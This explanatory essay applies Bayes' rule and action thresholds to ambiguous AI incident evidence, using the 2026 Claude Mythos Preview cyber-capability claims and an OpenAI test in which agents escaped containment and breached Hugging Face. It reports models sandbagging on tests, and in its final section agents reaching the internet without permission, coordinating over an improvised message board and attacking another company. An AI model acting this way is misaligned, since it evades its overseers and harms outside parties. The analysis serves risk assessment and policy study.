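# Acting on ambiguous incident evidence about AI capabilities

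## The decision after a single incident

An AI incident is an event or announcement that may provide evidence of what an AI system can do. For example, a model might get out of the closed environment in which its developer was testing it, or a company might report that its new system finds security flaws that human experts had missed. Such an incident usually has two possible explanations. One is a capability jump, a real increase in what AI systems can do that is larger than the recent trend would predict. The other is that somebody built the test badly, misread the result or oversold the product, as was suspected with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Regulators and AI companies often have to respond before anyone can tell which explanation is right. Their options range from a request for more data, to a pause of days or weeks, to a halt of many months.

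A decision after a single incident can be wrong in two ways. An *overreaction* is a burdensome measure taken in response to an incident that signalled little or nothing. An *underreaction* is too weak a measure, or none, in response to an incident that signalled a real danger. The underlying problem is what philosophers of science call *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In Manski's (2026) *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, a doctor can keep an at-risk patient under surveillance or treat aggressively. Aggressive treatment does more to prevent the illness, but surveillance spares the patient the side effects. Manski, an economist, insists that a list of pros and cons cannot settle the choice, because it depends on how large each effect is. The decision to pause AI testing also depends on the size of the effects, so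 it requires some arithmetic.

### How far one incident should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability. Write J for "there was a capability jump", N for "there was none" and E for the incident. The rule states that

P(J | E) = P(E | J) × P(J) / P(E),

and the same holds with N in place of J. Dividing the one equation by the other removes P(E), the overall probability of the incident, and leaves the odds form:

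P(J | E) / P(N | E) = [P(J) / P(N)] × [P(E | J) / P(E | N)],

or in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The *prior* is the probability that someone gives an explanation before taking the incident into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose an agency initially assigns a 2% probability to a jump, which is odds of 1 to 49, and the incident is five times as likely if there was a jump as if there wasn't. The posterior odds are then 5 to 49, which is a probability of 5/54, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 comparable occasions, 20 involve a jump and 980 do not. If an incident like this occurs in half of the jump cases and a tenth of the others, the agency will see 10 real signals and 98 false ones.

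Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a jump can still leave "no jump" almost ten times as probable, which puts the probability of a jump at about 9%. How impressive the incident looks doesn't matter either. An impressive demonstration that a marketing department would have staged whether or not there was a jump has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate. A second, independent incident with a ratio of 5 would raise the probability from 9% to about 34%, but two press reports of the same event count as one piece of evidence.

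### When the probability is high enough to act

Whether 9% is enough depends on the measure. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let C be the net cost of acting needlessly, the amount by which acting turns out worse than doing nothing when there is no danger. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the danger is real. Compared with doing nothing, the measure gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Its expected gain is therefore

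pB − (1 − p)C,

which is above zero when p is greater than

p* = C / (C + B).

Doctors know this as the treatment threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should treat a patient when no further test is available. They write the same quantity as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples from practice. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills and speed matters. They want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

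Consider two responses to the AI incident, with illustrative figures in arbitrary units of loss. A short pause loses little if it proves needless (C = 2) and averts much of the harm if the danger is real (B = 65), so its threshold is 2/67, or about 3%. A long halt averts more harm (B = 90) but loses far more if it proves needless (C = 30), so its threshold is 30/120, or 25%. At the prior of 2%, neither measure was worth taking. At 9%, the pause has an expected gain of about 4 units over doing nothing, while the halt has an expected loss of about 19. The same evidence therefore supports the pause but not the halt, and two officials who disagree about whether the incident "justifies action" may have different actions in mind.

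The halt is better than doing nothing if the probability that the danger is real is above 25%. Choosing the halt over the pause adds 25 units of benefit if the danger is real and 28 units of loss if it is not, so the halt is the best of the three options only if that probability is above 28/53, or about 53%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula requires p and the payoffs to be independent. This condition fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. The same mistake with AI is to define "real danger" as "a system that goes on to cause a disaster", which counts the chance of disaster twice, in p and in B. It is safer to define p as the probability that the system has the dangerous capability, and to include in B the chance that this capability leads to harm. The formula also assumes that nothing more can be learned before acting. A pause often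 gives time to learn more, so the simple threshold probably undervalues pausing.

### Why the inputs are hard to agree on

These calculations are quick once someone supplies the numbers, but for AI, equally well-informed people supply very different ones. For each combination of three priors and three likelihood ratios, the table gives the posterior and the best of the three options, using the costs and benefits above.

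| Prior | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1%: do nothing | 2.5%: do nothing | 9%: pause |
| 2% | 4%: pause | 9%: pause | 29%: pause |
| 10% | 18%: pause | 36%: pause | 69%: halt |

None of these priors is outlandish, and there is little evidence for choosing between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that colleagues with similar training and the same data often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be. The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI has not arrived, so every forecast that put it at a date now past has failed, and there are no successful forecasts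 of its arrival to show who forecasts it well. The study cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. A capability jump is a smaller event than AGI and can happen more than once, so a longer record of tested forecasts could build up. But the study cautions that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones.

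The likelihood ratio is also hard to estimate, because it requires two estimates: how often such an incident would occur with a jump in capabilities, and how often without one. False alarms have many causes, including test questions leaking into training data and developers tuning their systems to a benchmark, a standard test used to compare models. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI had paid for the development of a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Both facts became public only on the day OpenAI announced a model's performance on the benchmark.

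Tests can also understate what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weak evidence of safety. The developer is best placed to judge the evidence, because it knows the training data and internal test results and often doesn't share them, but it also has a commercial interest in how people interpret them.

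Outsiders mostly learn of incidents from the news, so what they hear about depends partly on what journalists choose to cover. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media-reported incidents as a possible early-warning signal but not as a measure of harm, because journalists' attention to a theme varies considerably over time. An increase in stories may therefore reflect more incidents or more press attention.

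That leaves C and B. People often argue that being unprepared for dangerous AI does far more harm than being over-prepared, so authorities should lean towards acting. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If dangerous capabilities arrive and nobody has prepared, the harm will be vivid and easy to attribute. If they arrive late, early spending on evaluators and monitoring will still have been useful. But hasty rules can favour large incumbents over start-ups, cripple defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. These harms are diffuse and slow, which makes them easy to leave out of C.

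Specialists call this level of disagreement *deep uncertainty*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of professionals who work on such decisions, adds disagreement about which consequences to consider. An AI incident can meet all of these conditions.

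Three methods offer a way to decide without an agreed prior:

- Robust decision making (RDM) tests plans against very many simulated futures, finds the conditions under which each plan fails and revises the plans accordingly.
- Info-gap theory ranks actions by how wrong the best estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable.
- Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an action's result in a given state of the world and the best result available in that state.

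These methods still require judgment. Someone has to decide which futures to simulate, what result counts as unacceptable, or which states belong on the list, and people can disagree about those choices too.

### The evidence dilemma

The policy version of this problem is usually called the "evidence dilemma", a name from a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The dilemma, as the report describes it, is that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

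The report gives an example of a measure that became outdated. Some rules take effect when the computing power used to train a model passes a fixed threshold. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power after training, when the model is answering, and this may weaken such thresholds. Waiting also has drawbacks, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month and major legislation usually takes years.

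The report makes no policy recommendations, but it does describe how several companies handled a similar case. In 2025 their tests could not rule out that new models might meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies released the models but added safeguards, even though nobody had shown that the danger was real. The safeguards were a modest burden compared with the enormous harm they might prevent, so even a low probability of that harm was enough to justify them. This doesn't show that the safeguards were strong enough, and Bengio and colleagues concede that evidence on how well such practices work remains limited.

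### The dispute over standards of proof

In 2024, a California bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, prompted a dispute over how much evidence a government should have before it regulates. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from those who want more evidence first. Newsom wrote that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence for the mass casualties the bill aimed to prevent.

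Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, wants governments to depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and admitted to having "a bias" (Fortune, 2024). The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the prior itself. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them, and they advise governments not to act on speculative figures.

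The threshold formula shows why this worry deserves an answer. Raising the benefit of the long halt from 90 to 10,000, because the harm might be catastrophic, lowers its threshold from 25% to 0.3%. The prior of 2% is then enough to justify halting everything before any incident has occurred. Sarma and colleagues likewise complain that vague appeals to catastrophic tail risks can defend almost any further spending on safety. Anyone who uses the formula has to defend the size of B as carefully as the size of p.

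Casper and colleagues reply that a very high standard of proof has a systematic effect, because some kinds of evidence are less likely to appear than others. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Harms that are hard to measure are studied less, and harms without precedent have left no data at all. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped make engineers complacent before the 1986 disaster. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If a fault destroys one flight in twenty, there is still a 63% chance of nine clean flights in a row, so by Bayes' rule those flights cut the odds of such a fault by only about a third.

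The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to look at who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that a given request is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process regulation goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents. In the formula, process rules have a small C, and they improve everyone's later estimate of p.

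They judge the size of that C too quickly, though. They call the downside of a registration requirement practically negligible next to the list of large-scale risks from AI, but it should be compared only with the part of those risks that registration would avert. The burden is harder to dismiss when a rule requires developers to run tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a policy article on the European Union's AI Act, warns that regulators have little guidance on when requiring an evaluation is proportionate to the burden on the developer. Without that guidance, regulators may protect the public too little or burden companies too much.

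In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues discuss at length, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take a position between the camps. They ask for a high evidentiary standard where policy is "highly committal". They also want policy to help generate evidence, and call for evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and monitoring, along with a plan made in advance that matches policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues find the article's milestones unworkably vague, and object that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The two groups are close in principle, since both would require stronger proof for weightier measures. The threshold formula has the same consequence, so it is incompatible with demanding firm proof before any measure at all, however minor.

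*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harms. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Weak evidence need not be excluded, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it changes the estimate very little.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the required evidence depend on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what alternatives exist. When several possibilities remain credible, it recommends checking whether the same action is justified under each. The short pause in the table nearly passes that check. It is the best option in six of the nine cells and at most about 9 units worse than the best in the other three. The long halt can be up to about 29 units worse than the best option, and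 doing nothing up to about 53.

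## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a capability jump or marketing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

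Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) made the meeting public three days later. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Kevin Hassett, director of the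 White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". They had not done so by the following week, when finance officials gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) describes a mood of dread there, with far more questions than answers.

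### The charge of marketing

Critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* summarises their suspicion that the company was drumming up attention until it had enough computing power to offer the model more widely. The Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, also reported that Anthropic was waiting for more computing capacity. If so, the restriction is weaker evidence of danger than it seemed. Turning away paying customers makes a company's warning more credible because the company gives up revenue, but it gives up much less if it could not have served them anyway.

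OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce disinformation or spam. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

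GPT-2 was a real advance on earlier text generators, but the feared harm did not occur. "Jump or marketing" is therefore too narrow a choice, because a developer can also be right about what a model can do and wrong about how much damage will follow. In the threshold formula, the GPT-2 case bears more on B, the benefit of acting, than on p. One case is also far too few to show how often such warnings are false.

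The two announcements also differed in how much outsiders could check. In 2019, the only way to find out whether GPT-2 would fill the internet with propaganda was to release it and watch. Anthropic, by contrast, described specific flaws that maintainers had since patched. For many other flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which conceal a document's contents but let people verify later that nobody has altered it. If Anthropic had been bluffing, these disclosures would have helped outsiders expose it.

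### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplied the best independent evidence available in April. It published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two types of test. In the simpler one, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

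Those tasks test skills in isolation, but a real attack on a company requires many steps in sequence, so AISI had built a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

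Three successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The gap between three complete runs and none could also be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and had three successes among their twenty runs, all three would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The averages of 22 and 16 steps are more informative because they also include the runs that fell short.

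The simulation was easier than a real attack. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In a second simulation, of an industrial control system, the model got stuck in the section of ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment.

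Even with these limits, the test had two advantages over Anthropic's announcement. AISI was not selling the model, and it reported all ten attempts on a task it had also given to earlier models. The result was good evidence of an improvement. A capability jump has to exceed what the recent trend would predict, and it was still unclear whether this improvement did, since AISI described the field as already improving rapidly.

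### What small models could reproduce

Within days of the announcement, two security companies tried to reproduce Anthropic's examples with models that anyone could use. Stanislav Fort, founder of the company AISLE, extracted the faulty code from each program and showed it to a range of mostly small, cheap models. The best-known example was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tested on it found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

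A user on the social network X then pointed out that one of these models also reported a flaw in the *corrected* version of the code. Fort called this a fair test, and on 9 April he published results for both versions. Six models completed three runs on each:

| Model | Faulty code flagged | Corrected code flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
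| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not measurable from 3 runs |

Three of the six models raised a flag in every run, whether or not the code was faulty, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag from them leaves the odds unchanged. If one function in a program of 200 has a serious flaw, a model that flags everything will flag all 200, and a programmer who reads its output learns nothing about where to look. Even a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability that a flagged function is faulty only from 0.5% to about 1.5%.

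The six models raised false alarms in 12 of their 18 runs on corrected code. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but a model with a false-alarm rate of one in three would have no false alarms in three runs about 30% of the time. The samples are tiny, and Fort suspects his prompts made the models more likely to report something.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Mythos Preview as one of Anthropic's partners, also found that models asked to look for bugs tend to report some whether or not the code contains any, and people then have to spend time dismissing them. Mythos Preview was clearly better in this respect, partly because it could often prove a flaw was real by building a working demonstration.

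The replications still showed that several of Fort's models could identify the correct mechanism of the FreeBSD flaw and roughly how large the error was. The models differed much more on the older OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b worked out essentially the whole problem and proposed a suitable fix, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe. A model that labels some code safe and other code faulty is at least responding to the code.

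The second company, Vidoc Security, used two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, inside a freely available coding tool. It gave them the relevant file and let each model decide how to divide it up. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the security library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly succeeded on two further examples. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

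So by April, public models could recognise some of Anthropic's showcase flaws when told where to look, which undermines the idea that only Mythos Preview could do this part of the work. This is much weaker evidence that public models could search an entire operating system without hints, and neither company attempted Anthropic's full attacks. *Needles and haystacks*, a check by another security company, Semgrep, shows how much the hints mattered. No model found the flaw when given the whole file, and none found it reliably when given the isolated function. They succeeded reliably only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked.

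Fort lists most of these limits himself, and writes that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable. Small models could have recognised an isolated flaw whether or not there had been a jump in *building* attacks, so the likelihood ratio of his result is also close to 1 for that question. Some readers still took his study as evidence that there had been no jump.

### Interests, selected examples and shared sources

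Anthropic had a commercial interest in an impressive announcement, which made one more likely even if there had been no jump. If a disinterested laboratory would announce a breakthrough in 90% of cases where there was one and in 10% of cases where there wasn't, its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 9. For a seller that would make the same announcement in 95% and 50% of those cases, the ratio is only 1.9. This can happen without the seller lying, if it gives itself the benefit of the doubt.

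The doubters also have a commercial interest, so the same discount applies to their claims. AISLE runs its own system for finding flaws, and Vidoc sells one. Both concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, which suits their business. Their results still count, especially since Fort published his transcripts and then a correction that weakened his headline, but the recorded runs deserve more weight than the conclusions.

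Anthropic also chose which results to publish, and the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that it had shown the public a "highlight reel". *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, reports that the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. But Anthropic had not said how often Mythos Preview flagged sound code. It reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, which does not measure false alarms among the reports the contractors did not see.

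The number of files scanned affects how much a few spectacular findings show about a model. Suppose an ordinary model finds a spectacular flaw in one file out of every thousand. It would almost never find one in each of three randomly chosen files. But if its developer scans 5,000 files and publishes the best three results, the chance of finding at least three such flaws is about 88%. The published examples would look the same in both cases. Vidoc noted that more than 99% of Anthropic's reported findings were still undisclosed in April. There was a good reason for this, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it meant outsiders could not tell how representative the published examples were.

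Then there is the problem of counting the same evidence more than once. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(E₁ | J) / P(E₁ | N)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, J) / P(E₂ | E₁, N)],

where J again means that there was a jump and N that there was none. The second factor asks how much more probable E₂ is under a jump *once E₁ has already happened*. If E₁ is Anthropic's announcement and E₂ is a newspaper article about it, the article was going to appear either way, so the second factor is about 1. Treating three such articles as independent evidence with a ratio of 5 each would multiply the odds by 125 and take a prior of 2% to 72% instead of 9%.

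Likewise, the meetings of bank chiefs would add independent evidence only to the extent that officials had seen something for themselves. Bessent and Powell were reacting to Anthropic's model, and an urgent meeting is a sensible response to a serious claim that may be false. Officials may have seen evidence of their own, since Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's abilities with the US government, but they did not publish any.

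The sceptics also shared a source. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Schneier, the AI critic Gary Marcus, the author Cal Newport and several security specialists all quoted the AISLE study. A reader who came across five well-known sceptics in one week was therefore mostly seeing the same set of experiments cited.

### Whether the April measures were justified

Decisions made in April should be judged on that month's evidence, not on later results. The evidence consisted of a seller's announcement with a few checkable examples, a government test with clear limits, and two replications that narrowed the claim without refuting it. The government test and the replications had not yet been published on 7 April.

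Warning the banks required very little evidence. Many of the executives were already in Washington, and checking defences against hackers is useful even if the alarm is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless warning does 1 unit of harm and a timely one does 50 units of good. A warning is then justified if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A prior of 2% and a likelihood ratio of only 2 give a posterior of about 4%. On these figures, the meeting was reasonable even for someone who thought Anthropic was probably exaggerating.

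Anthropic's restriction had larger downsides. Companies and hospitals outside the programme could not use the model to check their own software, and some of the flaws it would have found stayed unfixed. But the restriction gave the makers of widely used software time to repair it, and Anthropic could relax it at any time, whereas nobody can withdraw an ability from attackers after they have used it. The restriction therefore resembles the short pause in the earlier example, which was worth taking at a probability of about 3%. It was a defensible choice in April, whether the reason was caution, a shortage of computing power, or both.

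The evidence would not have supported a drastic step, such as ordering banks to take systems offline or banning models of this kind, and none of the authorities in Bloomberg's account took one. The response was weaker in that the restriction had no clear condition for ending it. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but did not say how well they had to work. Hassett spoke of officials having "figured everything out", which is not a condition anyone could check.

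### What later tests found

AISI soon received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Anthropic's partners had been using this version since 7 April, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The test that the public relied on in April therefore understated what the partners' version could do.

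AISI also tracks the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI did not know whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. The measure was close to its limit, because only six tasks took humans eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

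Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests into an index. Most of the tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The interval for Mythos Preview excludes zero, so its lead meets the definition of a capability jump for building attacks. This result partly overlaps with the earlier evidence because the index includes AISI's tests and some of Anthropic's.

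Epoch AI was much less sure about *finding* flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of credits to look for flaws, and a large search will find more than a small one even with the same tool. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, both of which Fort's small models had done badly.

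XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But the model was expensive, and giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports a forecast from Logan Graham, who leads this kind of testing at Anthropic, that within a year the model would probably look "quite dumb" beside newer ones. That would be an odd claim in a campaign to sell this model as exceptional, but it would help persuade customers that the next one will be better.

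In July Microsoft released the largest set of security repairs in its history and credited AI for the growing number. Counts differ depending on what is included. The Next Web's *Microsoft's record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* gives Microsoft's own figure of 622 flaws, while Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, counted 570. Tenable's *Microsoft's July 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 569 CVEs* (2026) puts the previous record, set in June, at 198. The new record is good evidence that AI had changed the search for flaws, but it shows little about what Mythos Preview in particular contributed, because Microsoft had used a scanning system that combines several models.

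Krebs on Security also reported that Anthropic's security team gave Mythos Preview 14 known flaws rated "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited, and the model produced working demonstrations for 13. Companies use such ratings to decide what to repair first. If the ratings are based on a human attacker with limited time, they can badly underestimate the risk from an attacker with a capable model.

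By October, consultants were describing a lasting change in how companies handled software flaws. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), an Accenture executive recalls that about 80% of early client conversations were about repairing flaws faster, while six months later about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach. Most of the people quoted work for firms that sell security services, and they were describing their customers' behaviour. Their accounts show that the alarm changed companies' budgets, which could have happened whether or not the alarm was accurate.

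Anthropic loosened the restriction in the same month. It gave qualifying professionals access, in three tiers, to its most capable models with fewer blocks on security work.

### The PHP alarm of October

On 21 October, officials from the United States to Japan warned about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker take control of a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) and CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* both report that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. Officials urged website owners to install the fix or consider taking their sites down. Wikipedia took some services offline until it could install the fix.

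OpenAI publicised its model's role, so its commercial interest was as strong as Anthropic's had been in April. That hardly mattered, because people could act without believing anything about the model. The flaws were in named software, outside researchers could examine them, and a repair was ready. The danger was almost certainly real, which justified even the disruption of closing a website for some hours. In April, officials had to judge what a model might find in unnamed software over the coming months, and the evidence justified little more than a warning and a restricted release.

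The PHP case is less clear-cut as evidence about AI. It shows that a model could help find a serious flaw that people had missed for decades, but not how much of the work the model did or how many false reports came before the true one.

### The pace of progress as a prior

A claim like Anthropic's is less surprising if AI is already improving quickly. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is now doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

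At that rate the length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with less than threefold if it doubles every eight months. A claim that a new model can do far more than last year's should therefore be much easier to believe than under the slower trend. But a capability jump means progress above the trend, which is harder to achieve when the trend is steep. The better reason to expect jumps more is that forecasters have repeatedly set the trend too low. AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and two models exceeded the new estimate within months.

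The growth rate is also more robust than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the working times could more than double or halve the task lengths. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

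None of this was available in April, so the November figures cannot justify a decision made then. But AISI had reached its 4.7-month estimate internally in February, so British officials had grounds for a higher prior than the public did when Anthropic made its announcement.

Better access to the companies would improve such estimates, up to a point. In October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who had seen it.

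## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: early warnings judged too weak to stop a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first evidence had reached OpenAI's staff weeks before the break-in, and they had to decide whether it was serious enough to stop a test. In the Mythos Preview case, by contrast, outsiders had to judge an announcement from a company with something to sell.

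### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

The models were working on a set of cybersecurity problems as *agents*, meaning that they carried out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August. The following dates come from that account, as reported by Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

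| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continues |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 8–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely from 11 July | None, because OpenAI does not know |
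| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its data are affected |
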